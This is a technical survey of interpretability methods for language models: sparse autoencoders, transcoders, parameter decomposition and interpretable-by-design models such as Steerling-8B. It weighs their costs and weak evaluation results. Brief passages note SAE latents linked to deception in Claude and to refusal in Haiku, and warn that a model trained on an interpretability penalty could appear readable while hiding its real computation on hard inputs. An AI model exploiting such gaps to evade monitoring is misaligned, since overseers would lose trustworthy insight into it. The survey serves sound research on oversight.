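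Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested subsets of the latents, each larger than the last, to reconstruct the activation on their own. Early latents therefore can't leave gaps for later, more specific ones to fill. In Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. But this evidence comes from first-letter spelling, and Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on board-game models.

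Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a related problem they call feature sharding, in which two latents add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction but are active in different contexts. In one SAE, for example, one latent responded to "the" and another to words such as "their" and "whose". The two latents were active together only seven times, but adding either one's direction had a similar effect on the model's output. Someone who examined only the first latent would miss some of the contexts in which the model uses this direction.

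### Why different runs find different latents

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that about 70% of latents differ between SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds. This makes it harder to treat any one latent as a basic part of the model, because if latents were simply the model's own features, both SAEs should find the same ones.

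One cause is that a few activations in language models are extremely large and dominate the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. SAEs trained with different seeds divide this direction among different sets of latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removed this component before training and added it back to the SAE's output. The share of the 50 most important latents that recurred across seeds rose to 73–99.5%.

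Some disagreement may also be harmless. When several latents together describe a plane or larger subspace, a different set of directions in that subspace may work equally well. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from Gerasimov and colleagues that the unstable latents mostly respond to rare surface patterns and have weak individual effects, but lie in subspaces that recur across runs. The subspace may then be a property of the model even if the individual latents are not.

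Agreement also depends on the SAE. In one comparison of two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, 94% of the latents in the first had a close match in the second. These SAEs were small, and the test allowed several latents to share the same match.

### SAEs with nearly random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result about the scores researchers use to judge SAEs. The team trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values and training adjusted only the rest. In another, each direction could move, but its cosine with the starting direction had to remain at least 0.8.

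| Test | Fully trained SAEs | Restricted SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can predict when a latent is active from a written description of it. A score of 0.90 is weaker evidence that the latents are meaningful than it appears, because nearly random directions score 0.87.

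The restricted SAEs still learned a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so directions with this limited freedom to move could still line up noticeably with real features. When the directions were completely fixed, training could still adjust when each latent was active.

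Some tests do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues found a larger gap between the two when they used five latents to detect a concept instead of one. Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents to try to control which name GPT-2 small predicted, and SAEs with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. High scores on the standard tests are still weak evidence for the learned directions, but that doesn't mean SAEs learn nothing.

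Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and matching sparsity. A direction counted as recovered if a latent matched it with a cosine above 0.8. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all belonging to the most common features. The directions were random and the features independent, so recovery could be easier or harder in a real model.

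### Weak results on practical tasks

SAEs could still be worth using if they helped people detect or change what a model does. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes were better than SAE latents at recognising harmful prompts, and it made SAE research a lower priority.

Other tests gave similar results. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in four situations where SAEs might be expected to help: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. On some datasets, probes that used SAE latents did better than logistic regression on the original activations, but on average they did worse in all four situations. Adding SAE probes to a set of other methods didn't consistently improve performance either.

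Wu and colleagues tested whether SAEs can be used to steer a model, which means changing its activations so that its text mentions a chosen concept. A judge model rated whether the text mentioned the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently, and the combined score ranged from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with SAE latents scored 0.165.

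A likely reason is that the concepts in these tasks were chosen in advance. A probe can use labelled examples to find the best direction for a concept, while an SAE learns whichever latents reduce the reconstruction error, so its latent for the concept may miss some instances or also respond to something else. Choosing the right latent is also difficult. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to select latents for the same steering test, the results were close to those of a common finetuning method but still worse than those of prompting.

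SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for, because they can suggest concepts that no one had labelled. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found latents that seemed to respond to flattery, deception and security flaws in code. Changing selected latents altered the model's output in line with their descriptions. But these were hand-picked successes, so they don't show how reliably the latents could detect such behaviour.

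Changing a single latent can have a large effect on a model's behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered every question in a set of 129 two-choice questions. Its accuracy fell to 48% when researchers at Anthropic added harmful intent to the questions, and rose to 93% when they also suppressed one latent associated with refusal. They did not report a broad test of what else suppressing the latent changed.

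### Why the best SAE can be polysemantic

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that the most accurate SAE for a given sparsity may have latents that mix concepts, which is the problem SAEs were meant to solve. They call the average number of active latents the rate and the average squared error the distortion. They measure polysemanticity as the average over latents of 1 − c², where c is the latent's highest absolute cosine similarity with any true concept. It is 0 if every latent matches one concept exactly.

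In the toy model, each concept is either present or absent, and the concepts' directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If every latent represents one concept, each concept that is present adds either one active latent (rate) or one unit of squared error (distortion), so average rate and distortion always add up to the average number of concepts present. A latent that represents two concepts at once can lower this total, because when both are present, one active latent removes two units of error.

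Suppose an SAE has only two latents for three concepts, A, B and C. A monosemantic SAE might represent B and C and make an error whenever A is present. An SAE that uses one latent for both A and B and the other for C makes an error when exactly one of A and B is present. The mixed SAE has a lower average error if B occurs with A more often than without A. For example, if A is present on 8% of inputs, B on 10% and both on 6%, the monosemantic SAE has an average error of 0.08, and the mixed SAE has an average error of 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06.

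More latents would solve this problem, but a tight limit on how many can be active still encourages latents to combine concepts that often occur together. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity depends on the training data as well as on the SAE's design. Their exact results rely on simplified concepts, so they don't show how large the effect is in a language model.

They also used the theory to judge existing interpretability scores. Allowing an SAE more active latents or more error should make lower polysemanticity achievable, so they checked whether each score improved when these limits were loosened. The automated interpretability score worsened in 89% of comparisons between TopK SAEs on Gemma. But the theory concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible at each setting, and a trained SAE may be far from that. The scores may therefore be wrong, or training may not have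 reached the lower polysemanticity that the looser limits allow.

In language models, the most active latents may be the hardest to interpret. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and ranked each one's latents by their average share of the total activation. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a judge used it to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the latent. The judge was right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The gap is small and did not appear in the Gated or JumpReLU SAEs, but misunderstanding a latent that is often strongly active affects many explanations.

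### Adding penalties to the SAE

An SAE is itself a trained network, so one can try to make its latents less polysemantic by adding a penalty to its training. Researchers had previously trained a smaller "meta-SAE" on the directions of an SAE's latents, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained the two SAEs together and penalised the main one for directions that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct from shared parts. The penalty is the average of exp(−eᵢ/σ²), where eᵢ is the squared error in reconstructing direction i and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows.

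In GPT-2 large, the best of nine settings reduced the average correlation between latents in whether they were active by 7.5%. Interpretability scores rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the squared reconstruction error increased by 9.3%. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their closest match in the ordinary SAE. The strongest penalty increased the correlations.

The examples also leave it unclear when splitting a latent is an improvement. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", with a score of 0.727. Levinson's SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too", which scored 0.681 and 0.174. Separating the two meanings makes sense, but the new latents were harder to describe accurately.

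*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (March 2026) tested a simpler change, a small L2 penalty on the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The decoder's columns had a fixed length, so the penalty effectively applied only to the encoder.

The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 in the SAE tested most closely. The researchers suspect that having fewer latents explains much of the gain in consistency. An ordinary SAE with 1,700 latents might have been just as consistent, but they did not train one for comparison. Average interpretability scores hardly changed, so greater consistency did not make the latents noticeably easier to understand.

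The reported improvement in steering is also less clear than it looks. Success rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the second figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents because they had no valid explanation. If they count as failures, it drops to 8.0%.

### Decomposing computations and weights

An SAE describes activations at one place in the network, but not how the network turns them into later activations. A transcoder decomposes the computation of an MLP layer by using a large set of sparse latents, like an SAE's, to reconstruct the MLP's output from its input. If latent i has the value zᵢ and writes along direction dᵢ, and a later latent j reads along direction uⱼ, the direct effect of i on j's input is zᵢ(dᵢ · uⱼ). Only zᵢ depends on the text, so researchers can calculate the rest once from the weights. With an SAE, the same path would pass through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the strength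 of the connection would vary with the input. Researchers can combine these effects into a graph of how the model reaches an answer. But the graphs describe the transcoder rather than the original MLP, need extra terms for its errors, and don't explain how the model computes its attention patterns. Anthropic judged that its graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Findings also differ on whether transcoders are as accurate as SAEs at the same sparsity.

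Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into simple components that add up to the original matrices, with only a few needed on any one input. A typical component reads one direction and writes another. The method could help separate real connections between features from the interference weights that come with superposition. The most developed version, VPD, divided about 28 million weights of a four-layer language model into 38,912 components. Only about 6,500 to 7,000 were in use, and this barely changed when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight. In transcoders for the same model, the number of latents in use grew with the number available, so VPD may be less prone to splitting. VPD trains the components so that any combination of those marked unimportant can be removed without changing the output. This only partly worked, because a deliberate search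 still found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. Shi and colleagues found no independent tests of the method, and nobody has reported using it on a model much larger than this one, which has about 67 million parameters.

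## What each approach costs and which models it can reach

Decomposing a trained network leaves it unchanged, while changing the training produces a different network that people then have to use. Most differences in cost follow from this. The table compares the main methods described so far with Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs designed to be interpretable. In its February 2026 announcement, *Steerling-8B*, the company claims that it can trace any token the model generates to concepts that people understand.

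| Approach | Capability lost | Computing needed | Works on existing models? | What it explains | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs and transcoders | None in the model people use | From hours for one small SAE to a large pretraining-scale budget for a full set | Yes | Much of the activity at the places analysed | Whatever the reconstruction leaves out, and features that latents mix or miss |
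| SoLU | Almost none with LayerNorm; without it, like making the model 30–50% smaller | Training under 1% slower | No | The strongest responses of more neurons | Features in weak activations |
| MoE-X | Almost none in small models | Memory for all experts | No | More properties have a neuron that detects them | Other things the same neurons respond to |
| Weight-sparse training | Large at equal compute | 100 to 1,000 times as much for similar ability | No | Small circuits for simple tasks | Behaviour outside those circuits |
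| Steerling-8B | Not isolated at full size; average score about 11% below six similar-sized models | A full pretraining run, plus concept labels for over a trillion tokens | No | The final step from concepts to words | How the earlier layers choose the concepts |

Only the method in the first row can be applied to a model that is already in use. The others require a new training run, and by the time it ends there may be a stronger ordinary model that people would rather use.

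### The price of decomposing a large model

OpenAI trained its SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE on GPT-4 needs to converge grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to n, so total computation grows roughly as n^1.65. Going from 16 million latents to a billion would therefore take about 900 times as much computation. This may be an underestimate, because if the number of tokens kept growing more slowly than the number of latents, each latent would eventually have almost no data to learn from.

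OpenAI wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. With the same number of latents active, SAEs for larger models also needed more latents in total to reach the same reconstruction error, so analysing a larger model with an SAE takes more compute.

These figures are for one place in one model, but following a computation requires SAEs or transcoders at many layers. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project trained more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. According to Shi and colleagues, this took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ operations, so the SAEs took at least 6 × 10²². In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026),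 Guide Labs reports that training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations in total. Training a full set of SAEs can thus take about as much compute as training a modest language model, although a single SAE takes far less.

Evaluating an SAE can take more compute than training it. A standard set of eight tests takes about 110 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents on a consumer graphics card, plus two and a half hours of setup. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 audit of these tests in which evaluation took roughly 500 to 650 hours on H100 chips, compared with about 84 hours for training the SAEs. Because latents vary between random seeds, a careful study also requires compute for several SAEs and for random controls.

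### What the model loses when reconstructions replace its activations

Researchers can measure what an SAE leaves out by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the predictions become. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did this at just one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network, and the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

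The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, the share of the damage from zeroing the activations that the reconstruction avoids. The two figures are compatible because zeroing the residual stream does enormous damage. Suppose it raises the loss from 2 to 12. An SAE that avoids 98.2% of that increase leaves the loss at 2.18, which is 9% above normal. Loss falls very slowly with compute. In the fits that Guide Labs made for ordinary language models, it falls as compute to the power −0.06, so one would expect a 9% higher loss from a model trained with about a quarter of the compute.

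The GPT-4 estimate dates from 2024, and the newer figures that Shi and colleagues collect use other units. In a 2025 Anthropic report, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with transcoders and measured the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that avoided reconstruction error terms. The share was 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer and 61% with a cross-layer transcoder of the same total size, whose latents can write to several later layers. Part of this gain may come from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer points where an error term could enter. A second score, based on single connections, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

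This loss affects users only if a developer runs the model on the SAE's reconstructions. Otherwise, the SAE reads a copy of the activations, and the model computes with the originals. The weakened version of GPT-4 existed only as a test. Steering a model with an SAE doesn't require reconstructions either, because a developer can add or subtract one latent's direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE cannot reconstruct.

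An SAE leaves the model itself unchanged, but the analysis is incomplete. If GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstruction performs only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, the analysis misses some of what sets GPT-4 apart from that weaker model. The missing part could include the most advanced abilities, which matter most for a safety analysis. An SAE can therefore show that something is present in a model, but failing to find it among the latents is weak evidence that it is absent.

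Running an SAE continuously as a monitor adds computation for every token. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 residual-stream coordinates, so an encoder with 16,384 latents performs about 38 million multiplications per token, roughly 2% of what the model itself performs. With a million latents, a straightforward encoder at one layer would use about as much computation as the whole model.

### When every user pays

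A change to training that weakens the model affects every answer it gives. If the change makes a model perform like an ordinary model that is 30% smaller, the developer needs 10/0.7, or about 14.3 billion, parameters to match an ordinary model with 10 billion. The increase is 43% rather than 30% because the penalty also applies to the added parameters.

Running the model then takes about 43% more compute per token. Training also takes 43% more if the amount of data stays the same. If the developer increases the data in proportion to the model's size, as is common when planning large runs, training takes 1.43², or about twice, as much compute. If a change makes the model perform like one half its size, making up for it takes twice the compute to run the model and, with data increased in proportion, four times the compute to train it. SoLU without the extra LayerNorm was in this range, and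 its penalty grew with size, so this calculation could underestimate the compute needed for a larger model.

*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay from the same Substack as the TinyStories experiments, argues that some loss of capability can be acceptable, since developers already accept some from other safety training. It also proposes restricting the constraint to the features that matter most for alignment and letting the model superpose the rest. This would reduce the loss, but developers would have to know in advance which features those are. For problems nobody anticipated, they would still have to analyse the model after training.

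Mistakes are also easier to correct in an SAE than in pretraining. If an SAE is bad, researchers can train another one on the same model. A mistake in pretraining may surface only after weeks of work, and tests on small models do not always reveal it. Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B for about 21 days on 320 A100 chips, using a training schedule that had done slightly better than the alternative in a test on a model with about a billion parameters. In the full run, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. The named and unnamed concepts also became entangled late in training, and about a third of the less common concepts did not respond to steering. Guide Labs had to train the model on another 150 billion tokens with a changed recipe, which raised its MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

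### Does suppressing monosemantic neurons improve a model?

Monosemantic neurons may themselves reduce a model's performance. In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a penalty meant to suppress such neurons, and report that the models improved. If they are right, a training method that makes neurons monosemantic might lower performance even when it seems not to.

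Their measure of monosemanticity for a neuron with the value z on some input is

φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ is the neuron's average value and S² its variance. The score is high when the neuron is far from its usual value, whatever the reason. Suppose a neuron is 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its score when active is (1 − p)/p, which is 99 if p is 1%. It makes no difference whether that 1% consists of texts in French or is split evenly between texts in French and recipes for soup. The measure detects rare, strong responses, and a polysemantic neuron can have those too.

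Wang and colleagues checked the measure against neurons that probes had identified as monosemantic for a programming language, a natural language or a type of text. These neurons scored higher on their own feature than on others. So the measure detects monosemantic neurons, but the check doesn't show that every neuron it detects is monosemantic.

The penalty also probably did not act on neurons in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues applied it to the output of whole transformer blocks, which is the residual stream and has no activation function. They count 5,242,880 neurons in a layer of the largest model, which is exactly the width of that model's residual stream (2,560) times the number of tokens it reads at once (2,048). The penalty therefore seems to have reduced extreme values of residual coordinates at particular tokens.

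Wang and colleagues used three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In two middle layers, they penalized the 2% of values with the highest scores by adding the logarithm of (z − z̄)² to the ordinary loss with a very small weight. They compared the result with ordinary training and with dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. They tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with either zero or five worked examples in the prompt.

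| Model | Average accuracy, no examples: ordinary / dropout / penalty | Average accuracy, five examples: ordinary / dropout / penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 46.7% / 46.5% / 47.8% | 39.1% / 39.3% / 40.9% |
| 410M | 52.1% / 53.0% / 53.0% | 44.2% / 44.1% / 44.8% |
| 2.8B | 56.4% / 56.9% / 57.5% | 46.7% / 46.8% / 47.1% |

The penalised models beat the ordinary ones in 17 of 18 comparisons on single test sets, but the average gains are only 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, and at 410 million parameters dropout did as well without examples in the prompt. The largest single gain for the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 2.4 points on SciQ, a set of 1,000 science questions, where each of the two scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On ARC-Challenge, another science test, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so small differences there mean little. Wang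 and colleagues stopped training after a tenth of Pythia's usual steps and acknowledge that the result may not hold for full training or other models.

They found that their monosemanticity scores fell as models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which they take as a sign that polysemanticity helps large models. The evidence is mixed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites 2026 work by Dravid and colleagues, in which recurring groups of neurons became more selective and monosemantic in larger models. Even a consistent decline in monosemanticity with size would not show that suppressing monosemantic neurons improves a model of fixed size.

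This is consistent with the methods that made toy networks more monosemantic without hurting performance, because those networks had at least as many neurons as features. The superposition hypothesis predicts that suppressing neurons reserved for rare features could improve performance in a narrower layer, where features have to share neurons. The study by Wang and colleagues is at most weak evidence for this.

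### Interpretable models with billions of parameters

Among published models that developers changed in order to make them easier to interpret, the largest is still the SoLU transformer from 2022, with about 50 billion parameters. Steerling-8B has 8.4 billion, but its design goes much further. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting only the next one. Between the last transformer layer and the output, Guide Labs inserted a module that splits the final activation vector h into three parts:

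h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, u is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns during training, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so each possible token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at a time. Guide Labs built the list of named concepts by tagging millions of documents, then trained a model to label over a trillion tokens with these concepts.

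The company claims that a model can be both interpretable and competitive. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, while the six comparison models averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% (LLaMA2 7B) to 67.3% (OLMo 2 7B). These models differ in data, architecture and compute, so the comparison cannot isolate how the concepts affect performance.

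Guide Labs also trained small models with and without the concept module on the same data, which is a fairer test. It concludes that the module causes a small, fixed offset in how the loss scales, which does not grow with model size. But the largest of these runs used about 1/250 of the compute of Steerling-8B. The fitted curves also imply that with unlimited compute the ordinary autoregressive model would reach a loss of 1.86 and the one with concepts 1.19, which is hard to believe. Guide Labs attributes part of the curves' excess steepness to the fixed length of the concept list. The module takes up 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models look worse than they should. This bias makes it difficult to tell from the small models how much the module raises the loss at 8 billion parameters.

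Guide Labs tried removing ε, which forces every prediction to go through the concepts, but kept ε because the loss of capability was too large.

The module explains only the network's last step, from concepts to words. The earlier layers, which hold most of the parameters and decide which concepts become active, are still a dense transformer whose neurons may be as polysemantic as any other's. The module itself still has superposition by the usual definition, although Guide Labs writes that it avoids this because every concept has its own learned direction. The reported matrix sizes imply an activation vector with about 4,000 dimensions, so more than 33,000 concept directions must overlap. To save memory, Guide Labs also confined the 100,000 unnamed directions to a subspace of at most 256 dimensions. The advantage of the design is that the concept directions are parameters of the model, so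 nobody has to search for them after training.

That advantage is visible in steering. With a concept's direction added to its activations, the final model scored 1.15 out of 2 for producing fluent text about the concept. The earlier checkpoint had scored 1.16 when asked for the concept in the prompt. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, steering with SAE latents scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. The two comparisons use different scoring rules, and Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B specifically to respond to this kind of steering. The company ran the Steerling-8B tests itself and used a language model as the judge.

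*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, tested whether interpretability methods could correct language models' errors, using Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model. For Steerling-8B, it replaced predicted concept activations with chosen values. The study concludes that such methods could not correct the errors, despite near-perfect internal representations. It describes the 33,732 concepts as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from general text, code and academic writing, so the list may have lacked concepts precise enough for the task. Changing concepts in the module also cannot redo the reasoning in the layers below it. The change alters which words are likely, and it can affect later reasoning only through the words the model writes.

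Frontier developers have published more about decomposing their own models than about training them to be interpretable. Researchers decomposed versions of GPT-4 and Claude that people were using, whereas the SoLU and weight-sparse transformers were research models. Outsiders have no access to the checkpoints of proprietary models, as Shi and colleagues point out, so they cannot fully repeat that work. Steerling-8B is easier for outsiders to check, as the outside test shows.

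### Training a model to look interpretable

If developers train a network to score well on a measure of interpretability, the score stops being independent evidence, because the network may reach it in a way that makes nothing clearer. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* gives the example of a neuron that responds to exactly one arbitrary type of token, which would count as monosemantic but explain very little. The essay also warns that a model might satisfy a penalty on easy inputs and handle difficult ones with whatever representation works best, even an unreadable one. That would be especially misleading, because the difficult inputs are often the ones people want explained.

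SAE scores can also be misleadingly high, but the problem is milder because the network under study does not change, so researchers can still test the latents against it. When the measure is part of the network's own training, the network can adapt to it.

The output of Guide Labs' model is a sum that includes each concept's contribution, so changing an active concept changes the scores of the tokens. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the model, therefore goes too far in arguing that training the module to match labelled concepts could make the model appear interpretable although the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. However, the sum doesn't guarantee that a concept's activation means what its label suggests. The model might use small variations in the activation of "investing" to carry information about something else, which is called concept leakage. Early in pretraining,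 Guide Labs counteracted this by feeding the correct labels to the output layer instead of the model's own predictions. It then phased the labels out, and by the end of training the model relied entirely on its own activations.

The concept loss itself leaves room for unclear activations. A label covers a whole passage, and the model predicts that a concept is present with the probability

1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ)

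where kₜ is the concept's activation at token t. If each of 50 tokens has an activation of only 0.05, the predicted probability is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.92. The model would then get nearly full credit for detecting the concept, although no token shows clearly where it is.

Guide Labs' measure of how much of a prediction comes from concepts has a similar weakness. It takes the sum of the absolute contributions of the named and unnamed concepts and divides it by that same sum plus the absolute contribution of ε. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and ε adds 1, the measure is 9/10, even though ε supplies half of the final score of 2. Steerling-8B scores 0.876, but because the measure counts named and unnamed concepts equally, that figure doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could put into words.

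Three of Guide Labs' four measures of interpretability closely follow terms in its training loss. For the fourth, a language model looks at the tokens that each concept's direction makes most likely and rates, from 1 to 5, how well they fit the concept's label. This is better evidence because nothing in pretraining rewards it directly, and the ratings still improved with compute across the small models. Steerling-8B reached 3.77, but its later training included a loss that pushed the output towards words associated with whichever concept was being steered, so the measure was no longer fully independent. More training didn't always help either. During the long pretraining run, the rating peaked near 4 in the first third and fell to 3.73 by the end.

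## Using both approaches on the same model

Developers can change how a model is trained and also decompose the trained network. A model that is both capable and readable would need both, because polysemanticity has two causes. Some of it is accidental, and better training could remove that part with little or no loss of performance. The rest improves performance, so removing it would make the model worse, and researchers would have to decompose it after training instead.

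Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic listed combining the two approaches as an option in 2022. Bricken and colleagues listed it again in 2023, but their published results came from decomposing a normally trained model. Ngugi goes further and argues that even a perfect sparse autoencoder would struggle with features that training has entangled.

Mencattini and colleagues also call for combining architecture, optimization and data, but they are concerned with polysemantic latents in an SAE, not polysemantic neurons in the network under study. In their toy model, making the latents cleaner increases the error or the number of active latents unless the data change. This is a reason to pay attention to data, but gives little support to the claim that developers should train language models differently.

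### Does a cleaner network help an SAE?

If training removes some polysemanticity and decomposition handles the rest, a cleaner network doesn't have to be easier to decompose. Ngugi's version of the argument works only if it is easier, and there is reason to doubt this for accidental polysemanticity because SAEs don't depend on the neuron axes. If we rotate all the activations and rotate the SAE's weights to match, every latent keeps the same value and the loss stays the same. An SAE can therefore do equally well whether features align with neurons or a rotation has mixed them.

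An SAE can also easily handle the kind of sharing that Lecomte and colleagues studied, because two latents can separate a neuron's positive and negative values. The latents fail only when both features are active at the same time, which rarely happens if the features are rare. Removing this kind of polysemanticity mainly helps people who read the neurons directly.

Reducing the overlap between feature directions would help an SAE more. But this overlap is superposition, the part of polysemanticity that improves performance, so reducing it at a fixed width makes the model perform worse.

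Even a network whose concepts did not overlap would not guarantee latents that each represent one concept. In Mencattini and colleagues' theory, the concepts are at right angles, yet the best SAE can still mix those that often occur together. In one of their training runs, an SAE with three latents for four concepts started close to a monosemantic solution and moved away from it as the reconstruction improved.

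Some changes to training could even make decomposition harder. SoLU, for example, seems to leave some features in small activations. A feature with an activation of 0.1 adds at most 0.01 to the squared error if the SAE misses it, while a feature with an activation of 4 adds up to 16. Minimizing this error therefore gives the SAE little incentive to learn a latent for the weak feature, even if that feature is important to the model's computation.

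### SAEs on models trained for interpretability

*Training for Interpretability* tested the combination by training SAEs on the finished TinyStories models. In the models that kept only the most active neurons, the SAEs needed fewer active latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The essay gives the direction of both changes but not their size, and each configuration had only one training run.

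The author had expected these models to be easier to reconstruct. The proposed explanation is that forcing most neurons to zero makes the activations sparse without separating the features in them. That is possible, but there are less interesting explanations too:

- SAEs normally reconstruct less accurately when they use fewer latents. The two changes may just be a different point on the same trade-off, in which case neither model is easier to decompose.
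- The scale of the activations may have changed. If the remaining neurons became twice as active to make up for the silent ones, an SAE with the same relative accuracy would have four times the squared error.
- Many neurons in these models were never active. The SAE needs no latents to reconstruct them, which could explain part of the fall in active latents.

Ngugi's L2 networks with GELU also had a higher SAE error than the baseline. Neither the number of active latents nor the scale of the activations explains this, but silent neurons, which always output zero, might. A silent neuron still has no variance after Ngugi's standardisation, so it adds nothing to the error. If four neurons were silent in the baseline and none in the L2 networks, the same relative accuracy would give 50% more error, close to the 55% that Ngugi found. The difference could also be due to chance.

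Neither experiment shows that cleaner training helped the SAE or gives good evidence that it hurt. A fair comparison would fix the number of active latents and report the share of variance explained. It would also measure how much each model's predictions worsen when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations.

### When the right answer is known

Korznikov and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Sparse Transformer*. Only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer of their model can be active at a time, and the neurons are fairly easy to interpret. A language model described each of 100 random neurons and used the description to predict when the neuron was active. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with equally wide layers scored 67%, so most of the gain came from sparsity. The sparse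 model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the first dense model to reach the same loss.

The output of each MLP layer is exactly the sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, scaled by its activation. The researchers could therefore check whether a decomposition found these vectors. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. To match the layer, each had 8,192 latents, with eight active at a time. For each neuron, they found the closest latent and measured the cosine between the two output directions.

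| Method | Unexplained share of variance | Average cosine with the closest latent |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 3.8% | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |

With 8,192 random directions in the layer's 256 output dimensions, the closest to a given neuron's direction would have a cosine of about 0.24. The SAE explained 96% of the variance and did better than random directions would, but it was far from recovering the neurons. Other SAE designs and other numbers of active latents gave the same ranking.

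The SAE has difficulty because thousands of output vectors have to overlap in 256 dimensions, so the layer's output is in superposition even though its neurons are mostly interpretable. The SAE's training data contains only the sum of these vectors, while the transcoder's also includes the input that determines which neurons are active. A transcoder of this size could in principle copy the layer exactly, but training produced a different solution that was almost as accurate.

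These results show that a network can have readable neurons and still be hard for an SAE to decompose. In a layer like this, people would learn more from the neurons than from the SAE. The results don't show whether the sparse model was easier to decompose than a dense one, because nobody knows the correct units of the dense model.

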